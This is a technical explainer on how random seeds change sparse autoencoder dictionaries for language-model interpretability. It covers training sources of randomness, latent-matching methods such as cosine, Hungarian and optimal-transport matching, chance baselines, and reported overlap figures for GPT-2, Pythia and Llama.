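# Seed dependence in sparse autoencoders and the limits of releasing one trained dictionary

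## Sparse autoencoders, random seeds and the meaning of replication

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into pieces a person can interpret. Each piece is a direction in the larger network's activation space, and the full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. SAEs have become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. However, if you train two SAEs on the same activations and change only the random seed, their dictionaries will only partly agree. This is a problem for anyone who downloads a single published dictionary and wants to know how far to rely on it.

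### What an SAE does to an activation vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model whose activation vector had 512 entries, one per neuron. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. The paper's example is a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

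The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons and gives each concept its own direction spread across many neurons. This is still a hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that SAE-like methods can return interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. But the hypothesis motivates the design of SAEs. If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, a network that must rebuild activations from a few directions might find the list.

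Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries and let the SAE have $m$ units, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. The SAE computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores $x$ once for each unit, the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero, and the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns the surviving scores back into a vector $\hat{x}$ of the original size. Each unit, or latent, owns one row of the encoder and one column of the decoder. The decoder column is the direction that goes into the dictionary. Many papers call a latent a "feature", but it helps to keep "feature" for the concept that a latent is supposed to stand for, since whether the two line up is much of what is in dispute. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss of the form

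$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, which some designs drop, penalises codes that use too many latents.

A toy example with two-entry vectors and four latents shows the steps. The biases are zero, and the decoder columns are $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$, $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$ and $d_4=(-0.8,0.6)$, each of length one. Each encoder row equals its decoder column. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) aligns the two this way at the start of training. For the input $x=(1,2)$, the four scores are 1, 2, 2.2 and 0.4. If $\sigma$ keeps only the largest, latent 3 stays at 2.2 and the rest become zero. The decoder returns $2.2\times(0.6,0.8)=(1.32,1.76)$. The squared error is $0.32^2+0.24^2=0.16$, so one latent has reconstructed most of the vector.

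### Four ways to make the code sparse

SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and in the penalty. The oldest of the four here, the ReLU-L1 SAE, sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty on the sum of the activations. This penalty grows with the size of each activation as well as the number of active latents, so it pushes true activations down. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder columns to match, so the standard recipe holds each column at length one.

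A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and needs no sparsity penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces a variant that keeps an average of $k$ scores per token across a whole batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, passes any score above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

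In the toy case, silencing latent 2 with a ReLU and the same encoder rows would require a bias of −2 or lower. A bias of −2 on latent 3 would cut its activation from 2.2 to 0.2. A threshold of 2.1 on both latents silences latent 2 and leaves latent 3 at 2.2.

Three numbers turn up in nearly every SAE paper. Width is the number of latents, $m$. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token; Bussmann and colleagues, for instance, set it at 16, 32 or 64 for widths from 3,072 to 24,576 on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, write it, over a set of tokens $k$ with mean activation $\mu$, as

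$$1-\frac{\sum_k\lVert x_k-\hat{x}_k\rVert^2}{\sum_k\lVert x_k-\mu\rVert^2}$$

If the mean were zero, the explained variance for the toy vector would be $1-0.16/5=0.968$. Gao and colleagues report the fraction subtracted from 1, which they call normalised error, so a low normalised error corresponds to a high explained variance.

Neither version measures whether the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by packing its directions densely into the space, but its dictionary would have no useful structure.

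### What a seed controls

Software draws its "random" numbers from a generator that starts from a chosen integer, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. SAE training uses these numbers in several places.

The first is the initial weights. Gao and colleagues choose the initial decoder directions uniformly at random, and gradient descent then updates them from that starting point.

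The random seed can also affect the training data. Bricken and colleagues ran their model over 40 million passages of text, took the activations of 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors. Training used just over 8 billion of them, without repeats, in batches of 8,192. The shuffle therefore determined the order of the training data and which vectors, nearly a fifth of the total, were left out. Training code that cannot store that many vectors keeps a rolling buffer of activations in memory, draws batches from it at random and refills it as it empties. Those draws also depend on the seed.

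Some recipes also use random draws to revive dead latents, which have stopped activating on any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues pointed each dead latent at an input drawn at random with probability proportional to the square of the loss, which favored inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the leftover reconstruction error, which involves no random draw. The seed therefore affects more of the training run in some recipes than in others.

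This makes "trained with a different seed" ambiguous. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the initial weights between seeds, and every SAE saw the same data in the same order. Their results don't measure how much more the dictionaries would diverge if the data order also changed. Barez and colleagues list initial weights, data order and randomness in the optimiser as sources of instability.

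Reusing a seed can also mislead researchers, by making separate SAEs look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, were all initialised with the same seed. Another group had good success matching latents between SAEs on adjacent layers of those models, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably depended on the shared initialisation.

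Even with the seed fixed, two runs may not come out identical. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps matters. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives a slightly different result from adding 0.2 and 0.3 first. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary with the chip, the software version and sometimes from one run to the next. Rounding errors carry over from each training step to the next. In a TopK SAE, two latents may be nearly tied for the last place, and a difference in the final digit can change which of them stays active and learns from that token. Software settings can force a repeatable order, but this usually slows training. These discrepancies start out far smaller than the difference between two sets of initial weights, but Bricken and colleagues trained for a million steps, and the gap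 may not stay small for that long.

### Why the numbering of latents means nothing

Two SAEs cannot be compared by matching latent 1 with latent 1, latent 2 with latent 2, and so on, because the order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose show this with a shuffled copy of a trained SAE, in which the encoder rows, decoder columns, encoder biases and any thresholds are all rearranged in the same random order. Every latent still detects the same thing and writes the same direction, and the sum in the decoder does not depend on the order of its terms. The copy therefore gives the same output as the original on every input, although the two weight files look different.

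The toy dictionary shows how badly an index-by-index comparison can fail. The standard measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose a second run finds the same four directions but stores them in the order $d_3, d_1, d_4, d_2$. The cosines between directions at the same index are then 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.6, an average of 0.3, even though the two dictionaries contain the same directions.

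A label like "latent 4,211" therefore identifies a latent only within one weight file. Comparing files requires first matching the latents in one to those in the other, where matches exist, and the result depends partly on the matching rule.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness checks

Scientific fields use the terms "reproduction", "replication" and "robustness check" in conflicting ways, so this section defines them for SAEs. A reproduction repeats a training run with the same code, data, settings and seed. A replication changes only the seed. A robustness check changes settings such as the width, sparsity level or activation function.

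Gao and colleagues published their training code along with a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Running that code on the same activations, with the original settings and seed, and comparing the result with the published weights would be an attempt at reproduction. Comparing the dictionaries index by index is legitimate here because both runs start from the same weights in the same order. A match would show that the published file came from the stated recipe, but not whether the dictionary's contents came from the language model or from the choice of seed.

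Repeating a training run with different seeds can help show which latents arose by chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data and settings but a different seed for each. A latent found in any one run can therefore be looked for in the other 95.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports both a replication and a robustness check on the same small dictionary of 512 latents. A second seed at the same width recovered matches for 91.8% of them, but only 59.2% had a match in all of the larger dictionaries as well. A latent can easily have a match under a new seed and lose it when the width changes, so a paper that reports only a seed test has not ruled out failure across widths.

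Researchers sometimes use these words differently. Bricken and colleagues published a "replication" by Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, who trained his own SAEs on a different one-layer model with his own code. Like them, he found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. In the terms above, this is closer to a robustness check, and a fairly demanding one, because the researcher, model and code all changed at once.

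Nanda also reported in his comment that more than half of his latents activated on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that nearly all of these shared almost the same encoder direction. That direction recurred under other random seeds, which he took as a sign that it was a real property of the model, though he could not interpret it. Bricken and colleagues had seen a cluster of ultra-rare latents in their own runs and judged it an artifact of SAE training. Recurrence across seeds cannot settle this disagreement, because the training procedure was the same for every seed, and an artifact of that procedure would recur as reliably as a property of the model.

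### What a release contains, and what people hoped to find in it

A typical public release includes the final weights (the encoder and decoder matrices, the biases, and any thresholds) and a description of the settings, which names the language model, layer, width and sparsity level. Many releases add code for loading or training SAEs and a web viewer that shows the text on which each latent activates. The large collections cover many layers and several widths, but they usually hold one run for each combination of settings. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report how stable their latents are across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss. A user who has only one run per setting would have to retrain the SAE to measure this, and would need the data and the training recipe to do so.

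Seed dependence would not be very troubling if an SAE were only a convenient way to sort activations, because different ways of sorting them can be equally useful. But some researchers hoped for a complete list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose quote a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and a 2023 essay by Chris Olah, in which such a list might support a guarantee that a model will never lie. Bricken and colleagues were more careful. They said they were agnostic on whether models are really composed of features, but added that similar features in separately trained models suggested that features have some existence beyond any one model.

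Paulo and Belrose argue that the stronger hope assumes there is a single objective decomposition for SAEs to uncover, and they tested this by changing the random seed. In their largest case, only 30% of latents recurred in a second run. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. How much this matters depends on the use. A detector for one concept needs only one good latent, and it may not matter that another run would have lacked it. But certifying that a model contains no feature for deception requires the whole list, and a second seed that produces new interpretable latents is direct evidence that the first list was incomplete.

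## How to match the latents of two dictionaries

A latent counts as new only if you can't find a match for it in the other dictionary. The usual method is to scale every direction to length one, compute the cosine between each latent in one dictionary and each latent in the other, pair the latents, set a cutoff for what counts as a match, and compute a score. Researchers make different choices at most of these steps, so two published overlap figures may not measure the same thing.

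### From two weight files to a cosine matrix

Call the dictionaries A and B, and let $d^A_i$ be the decoder column of latent $i$ in A. The cosine matrix has one row for each latent of A and one column for each latent of B:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\langle d^A_i,\,d^B_j\rangle}{\lVert d^A_i\rVert\,\lVert d^B_j\rVert}$$

Dividing by the lengths loses nothing, since a column's length can be traded against the size of its activations.

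Training code often rescales the activations before they reach the SAE. Scaling every coordinate by the same factor preserves the angles between vectors, but scaling each coordinate by its own factor changes them. Two dictionaries trained with different per-coordinate scalings are not comparable until someone undoes the scaling. Gerasimov and colleagues fold the scaling back into the weights before they normalise the decoder.

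You could also build the matrix from the encoder rows, though most studies use only the decoder. The two choices can match latents differently, because a latent's encoder row and decoder column can diverge during training even if they start out aligned.

### Nearest neighbours or one-to-one pairs

Suppose each dictionary has three latents and the decoder cosines are

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.60&0.10\\0.88&0.40&0.20\\0.15&0.30&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

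Nearest-neighbour matching gives each latent of A whichever latent of B has the highest cosine with it. A1 goes to B1 at 0.90, A2 also goes to B1 at 0.88, and A3 goes to B3 at 0.75. The average of these row maxima is the mean maximum cosine,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j C_{ij}$$

which here is $2.53/3=0.843$. All three latents clear a cutoff of 0.7.

Hungarian matching allows each latent only one partner and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine. With three latents in each dictionary, there are six possible pairings. The best has a total of 2.23 and matches A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, but only two of these matches have a cosine above 0.7. The algorithm finds the best pairing without listing them all, which matters because the number of pairings grows as the factorial of the dictionary width.

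| Rule | Cosines it keeps | Mean | Matches at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, from A to B | 0.90, 0.88, 0.75 | 0.843 | 3 of 3 |
| Nearest neighbour, from B to A | 0.90, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.750 | 2 of 3 |
| Hungarian | 0.60, 0.88, 0.75 | 0.743 | 2 of 3 |

The rules give different matches because A1 and A2 both point close to B1. Nearest-neighbour matching matches both to B1, which is reasonable if you want to know whether B contains anything like a given latent in A. It's a poor test of whether the two dictionaries contain the same latents, because B2 has no good counterpart in A and the A-to-B score doesn't reflect this. The score also depends on which dictionary you start from.

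Hungarian matching is symmetric, but here it leaves out the pair with the largest cosine in the matrix, A1 and B1 at 0.90. It assigns B1 to A2 instead because A1 has a tolerable second-best match and A2 doesn't, which makes the total cosine higher. The count of two is sensible, but anyone who looked up A1 would read that it has no match.

The two rules usually agree on real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared latents was essentially unchanged when they swapped Hungarian matching for maximum cosine. Most latents got the same cosine under both rules, and where the maximum was higher, the nearest neighbour was already matched to another latent, like B1 in the toy case. Gerasimov and colleagues, who use nearest neighbours, compared the sets of matched latents under the two rules and got an intersection over union of 0.978, meaning the rules agreed on about 98% of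 the latents that at least one of them matched. Both comparisons used dictionaries of equal width. If B is four times as wide as A, one-to-one matching leaves three quarters of B unmatched, so nearest neighbours are the more natural choice.

Hungarian matching can also take a lot of time and memory. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows with the cube of the width, so doubling the width can multiply that time by eight. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), one comparison at 65,536 latents took a few hours on a multi-core processor. The similarity matrix at that width has 4.3 billion entries, or about 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. Nearest-neighbour matching needs only the maximum of each row, so a program can compute the matrix in blocks without storing all of it.

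### Turning pairs into a score

Paulo and Belrose use the strictest definition of a match. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on decoder cosines and once on encoder cosines, which gives two pairings $\pi_{\text{dec}}$ and $\pi_{\text{enc}}$. Latent $i$ of A counts as shared if

$$\pi_{\text{dec}}(i)=\pi_{\text{enc}}(i)=j,\qquad \cos(d^A_i,d^B_j)\ge 0.7,\qquad \cos(e^A_i,e^B_j)\ge 0.7$$

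where $e^A_i$ is the latent's encoder row. In the toy case, the pair A2–B1 has a decoder cosine of 0.88 but would still fail if the encoder pairing sent A2 somewhere else. The requirement that both pairings agree does a lot of the sorting. In their dictionaries, latents with the same partner under both had an average cosine of 0.72, and latents with different partners averaged 0.33.

A comparison of two runs gives only a yes or a no for each latent. With more runs you can estimate a frequency. Gerasimov and colleagues choose one run as an anchor, number the other $N$ runs from 1 to $N$, and estimate the reappearance probability of anchor latent $i$ as

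$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d^{(0)}_i,d^{(k)}_j\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

They call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With their 95 comparison runs, a stable latent appeared in at least 91 and an unstable one in at most four.

Few groups have the compute for 96 runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three seeds per setting and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the others. This label is much noisier, since a latent that reappears in 70% of runs would be called stable only 49% of the time. They also trained a set of five seeds, where the same latent would need a match in all four others and would be called stable only 24% of the time. Studies with different numbers of seeds therefore mean different things by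 "stable", even if they use the same cosine cutoff.

Song and colleagues avoid the cutoff altogether. Their score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|\langle d^A_i,\,d^B_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert d^A_i\rVert\,\lVert d^B_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

For the toy matrix this is $2.23/3=0.743$. With more than two runs, they average it over all pairs of runs. The absolute value means a direction and its exact opposite count as a perfect match. This suits theories of dictionary learning in which coefficients can be negative. SAE activations normally can't be negative, so latents that point in opposite directions aren't interchangeable, although near-opposite pairs are probably too rare to change the average much.

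Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on synthetic data, where they knew the true directions. With 16 true directions and 16 latents, PW-MCC closely tracked recovery of the true directions throughout training. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, the latents' match to the true directions was 0.95, but the match between runs was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same direction equally well and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, the match to the true directions was 0.75 and the match between runs was 0.60. A low PW-MCC can therefore accompany either good or poor recovery, and nobody can check which applies to a language model because its true directions are unknown.

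PW-MCC also can't be converted into a percentage of shared latents. If its value is 0.80, every matched pair could have a cosine of 0.80, so all of them would exceed a threshold of 0.7. Or 77% of pairs could have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.30, so only 77% would exceed it.

### How far 0.7 is from chance

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a loose standard for "the same direction". A latent at that angle captures only 49% of its partner's squared length. Two latents that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other, since twice 46 degrees is slightly more than a right angle. A latent in one run can therefore match a latent in a second run, which matches one in a third, even though the first and third don't match.

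The argument for 0.7 is that unrelated directions come nowhere near it. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$, and the best of $m$ random directions reaches roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

For 16,384 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the formula gives 0.16, slightly above the actual average best cosine of about 0.14. The probability that any one random direction has a cosine above 0.7 is less than one in $10^{100}$.

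Random dictionaries have a higher mean maximum cosine in lower-dimensional spaces. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, and divided the mean maximum cosine by the value for random dictionaries. A TopK SAE ended at 0.73, which was 2.44 times random, so chance gave about 0.30. A score of 0.73 in GPT-2 Small at 16,384 latents would be around five times chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends comparing every stability score with a random baseline for the same metric. In some short training runs on stored activations, the reconstruction loss looked converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of that baseline.

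But random directions are too easy a baseline to beat, because real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and SAE latents follow the activations. If both runs have a few hundred latents in the same low-dimensional subspace, many will lie close together without representing the same concept. In 10 dimensions, about one random direction in 120 has a cosine above 0.7 with a given direction, so if each run had 300 latents there, more than nine in ten would have a match by chance.

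To test part of this worry, Lim and colleagues multiplied every direction in one dictionary by the same random orthogonal matrix. This rotation preserves every angle inside the dictionary, so its clusters and near-duplicates survive, but it removes any correspondence with the other dictionary. Their dictionaries had 8,192 latents in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and no rotated pairing exceeded 0.7. So the crowding of directions within one dictionary doesn't produce matches by itself. But the rotation also moves the dictionary out of the region where the activations lie, so the test can't rule out accidental matches between two dictionaries that crowd into the same region.

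As a different control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same recipe on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The stable fraction collapsed over a wide range of cutoffs, whereas SAEs on the trained model kept a large stable set. The recipe alone evidently doesn't make latents recur. Some SAE designs need their own control. Archetypal SAEs, for example, anchor each direction to points in the data. If two runs share the anchors, their directions may agree even before training, and an untrained dictionary of the same design is then a fairer baseline than random directions.

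Within the plausible range, the choice of cutoff changes the percentages of stable and unstable latents more than the comparisons between SAE types. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cutoff, the stable fraction fell and the unstable fraction rose for every SAE type they tried, but the ranking of the types did not change. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosine similarities of matched latents form two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated pairs, so a cutoff between the clusters is a natural choice.

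Song and colleagues also checked whether latents with higher cosine similarity have more similar meanings. They matched latents between two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, used an automated pipeline to write an explanation of each latent, and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with cosines between 0.07 and 0.11, 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58, with 20 pairs in each group. The trend is clear, but the top group spans 0.58 to 1, so these averages don't show whether 0.7 is a better cutoff than 0.6 or 0.8.

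### Matching by activations and by effect

Decoder cosine compares what two latents write and ignores when they are active. To compare the timing, run both SAEs on the same text. If $h_j(t)$ and $h_k(t)$ are the activations on token $t$ of a latent from each dictionary, their activation similarity is the cosine between the two lists of activations:

$$\rho_{jk}=\frac{\sum_t h_j(t)\,h_k(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t h_j(t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t h_k(t)^2}}$$

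The similarity between two latents' activations is 1 if the activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that this similarity and the decoder cosine don't constrain each other, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly.

Matching latents by decoder cosine can give different results from matching them by activations. Suppose runs A and B each use two latents for the same direction, one for questions and one for all other text. A's question latent and B's other-text latent have a decoder cosine of 1 but are never active together. Now suppose two perpendicular directions always occur together in the text at equal strength, and each run has a separate latent for each direction. A's latent for one direction and B's latent for the other then have identical activations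 but a decoder cosine of 0.

Matches between trained dictionaries seem to be more reliable, at least among the latents that recur. Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of each stable latent with those of its best match in another seed, and the median correlation was 0.90. For the second-best match it was 0.03 or less. This is also the best available evidence that matches in crowded regions are not accidental, because latents that are close only by chance should not tend to be active on the same tokens. Agreement was slightly higher in the most crowded tenth of latents (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87).

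*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared the two kinds of matching on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Instead of decoder cosines, one kind used "activation footprints", each latent's average activation on each of 50,000 images. On each of the three consistency measures, the dictionary-learning methods ranked in the same order whether Hungarian matching used footprints or decoder cosines. This supports comparing methods with decoder cosines, which require no data. The two matchings may still have paired different latents, and a footprint can't distinguish latents that respond to different parts of the same image.

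People who want to edit a model care about a third kind of similarity, which compares effects. Remove latent $j$'s contribution from the activation, record how the model's output changes on each input, do the same for latent $k$, and take the cosine between the two sets of changes. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map $J$, this causal similarity splits into two factors:

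$$s_{jk}=\rho_{jk}\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)$$

Two latents can't have similar effects unless they are active together, because the cosine after the map is never more than 1. Being active together isn't enough, since an activation similarity of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.7 after the map give a causal similarity of only 0.63. The map can also bring perpendicular directions together, so latents with a decoder cosine of zero may have the same effect. Real models aren't linear, so the formula is only a first-order approximation for them, but it explains why latents matched by decoder cosine can have different effects. Li (2026) found in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that, in three vision settings, removing a latent's match reproduced the effect of removing the latent itself for only 12% to 70% of matched pairs.

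### Splitting a match between several latents

All the methods so far either match a latent to one whole partner or leave it unmatched. This fails when one run uses a single latent where another uses two. Suvorikova and colleagues replace the pairing with optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving material from one set of places to another with the least total effort.

Each latent of A starts with an amount of mass equal to its share $a_j$ of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is the average of its squared activation. Each latent of B must end up with its own share $b_k$. Moving mass from $j$ to $k$ costs $c_{jk}=2(1-\rho_{jk})$ per unit, which is 0 for latents with proportional activations and 2 for latents that are never active together. The transport plan $P$, whose entry $P_{jk}$ is the mass that moves from $j$ to $k$, minimises

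$$\sum_{j,k}c_{jk}P_{jk}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,a\otimes b)$$

subject to its rows summing to $a$ and its columns to $b$. The second term is an entropy penalty of strength $\varepsilon$, which spreads the mass out and makes the plan unique and quick to compute. The sum of costs is a distance between the whole dictionaries, and the fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ gives the part of latent $j$ that went to latent $k$.

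Suppose a latent in A is active on the same inputs as B1 and B2 combined, and B1 and B2 are never active together. Inputs that activate B1 account for 64% of the A latent's energy, and inputs that activate B2 account for the other 36%. Its activation similarity is $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$ with B1 and $\sqrt{0.36}=0.6$ with B2. One-to-one matching with a cutoff of 0.7 pairs it with B1 and leaves B2 with no counterpart. The transport plan sends 64% of the mass to B1 and 36% to B2. The transport cost is $0.64\times0.4+0.36\times0.8=0.544$, so even a clean split counts as some disagreement.

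In SAEs with 64 latents trained on TinyStories-1M, a small language model trained on children's stories, two latents from different seeds both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The transport plan sent about 99% of the first latent's mass to the second, but the second received only 55% of its mass from the first. A yes-or-no match would not have shown this asymmetry.

The results of this matching method can depend on the text. On the same five SAEs, the average cost between seeds was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families, a difference of about 2.6%. Sampling error in the documents could not explain the gap, which also remained after allowing for the choice of seeds. The result did not generalise to three larger models, where the confidence intervals for the same comparison all included zero with ten seeds per model. The topic difference also depends on how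 latents are weighted. On TinyStories-1M, its z-statistic was 15.0 when latents were weighted by energy and 1.5 when they were weighted equally.

The entropy penalty is the main drawback, because it gives even a dictionary compared with itself a positive distance. At the strongest setting tried, correcting for this removed about three quarters of the difference between topics. An optimal-transport distance is therefore hard to interpret without its value of $\varepsilon$, and distances computed at different values aren't comparable.

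Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, apply the same mathematics to a single pair of latents. They represent each latent by the hidden states on which it is most active, weighted by activation strength, and measure how far one latent's weighted states must move to match the other's. Two latents can be close even if they are active on different tokens, as long as their contexts are similar. The method was designed for SAEs on different layers, whose decoder columns are in different spaces. For two seeds on one layer, decoder cosine is available and takes much less compute.

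### What a report of overlap must state

The percentage of latents that match is of little use unless the report states which vectors were compared (encoder, decoder or both), the pairing rule and the cutoff. For nearest neighbours, it should also state which dictionary the search started from. A curve of the match rate over several cutoffs is better than one number, and a random baseline computed with the same pairing rule should appear beside it.

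The choice of denominator for the share of stable latents can matter more than any of these. Lim and colleagues trained one set of SAEs with 256 active latents per token, and only 21% of the latents met their minimum of 100 activations on the test text. Stable latents made up 3.4% of the whole dictionary but about 16% of the latents that met the minimum. Both figures are correct, but either alone would give a misleading idea of the run.

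A report of a matching result should include the number of seeds and what else changed between runs. Lim and colleagues kept the data order fixed and note that this probably makes seeds easier to match. Nine runs yield 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so the pairs aren't independent. The choice of seeds can also add more uncertainty than the choice of documents. In the TinyStories comparison with five seeds, the standard error was 0.0038 from seeds and 0.0018 from documents. If the match uses activations, the report should also identify the evaluation text.

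An average can hide poor matches among rare latents. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, the 127 matched pairs that activated most rarely had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, while the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96. Researchers should also report how they chose the configuration. Song and colleagues swept over settings for each SAE type and kept the one with the highest final PW-MCC, so their headline value of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs is the highest from that sweep. Choosing settings for reconstruction alone might well give a lower value.

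## How much is shared when only the seed changes

Early comparisons suggested that the seed hardly mattered. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU-L1 SAEs on the residual stream (the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to) of GPT-2 Small. They compared each latent with its nearest neighbour in a dictionary from another seed and concluded that the two runs had learned similar features. According to Paulo and Belrose, this work and a 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues found that more than 90% of latents recur between GPT-2 seeds.

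Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs "end to end", to preserve the language model's output instead of reconstructing the activations at the SAE's own layer. Two SAEs trained this way from different seeds learned quite different features. The features agreed again when training also required the activations at later layers to stay close to the originals. All of these SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty, so changing the training objective was enough to remove the agreement and restore it.

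Paulo and Belrose found much less overlap, and suggested that this was because the earlier dictionaries had fewer latents and used ReLU instead of TopK. Smaller size doesn't fit Braun and colleagues' dictionaries very well. These started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, and the one compared in detail still had about 26,000 live latents after training. The activation function is the better candidate, because when Paulo and Belrose trained several types of SAE on GPT-2, the types with an L1 penalty overlapped more between seeds than TopK did.

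### Nine seeds on Pythia-160M

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The training data was the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection that Pythia was also trained on. Under their strict matching rule, the SAEs from the first two seeds shared 42% of their latents.

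A latent missing from one run might still appear in another, so they trained seven more SAEs. For every group of two to nine runs, they took each run in turn and measured the share of its latents that had no counterpart in any other run of the group. This share was about 58% with two runs and still about 35% with all nine.

That decline is very slow. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each new run, the share still unmatched after eight other runs would be $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%. Latents must therefore differ a great deal in how likely they are to recur, so the 42% average describes few of them. Paulo and Belrose found that a power law with an added constant fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. They take this to mean that some latents would never be matched, although the fit extrapolates from nine runs.

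Paulo and Belrose's largest dictionary had 131,000 latents and was trained on an MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. Only 30% of its latents were shared across seeds. It has four times as many latents as the Pythia dictionary, but Llama's activation vectors are more than five times as long, so it is somewhat smaller relative to the space it has to cover. They conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale.

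Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unshared latents were interpretable. They had a language model write an explanation for every latent in two of the Pythia dictionaries, based on 40 examples of text that activated it. A model then used the explanation to predict which of 200 passages activated the latent, half of which did. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of latents scored above 0.8. Latents that recurred in more seeds scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well.

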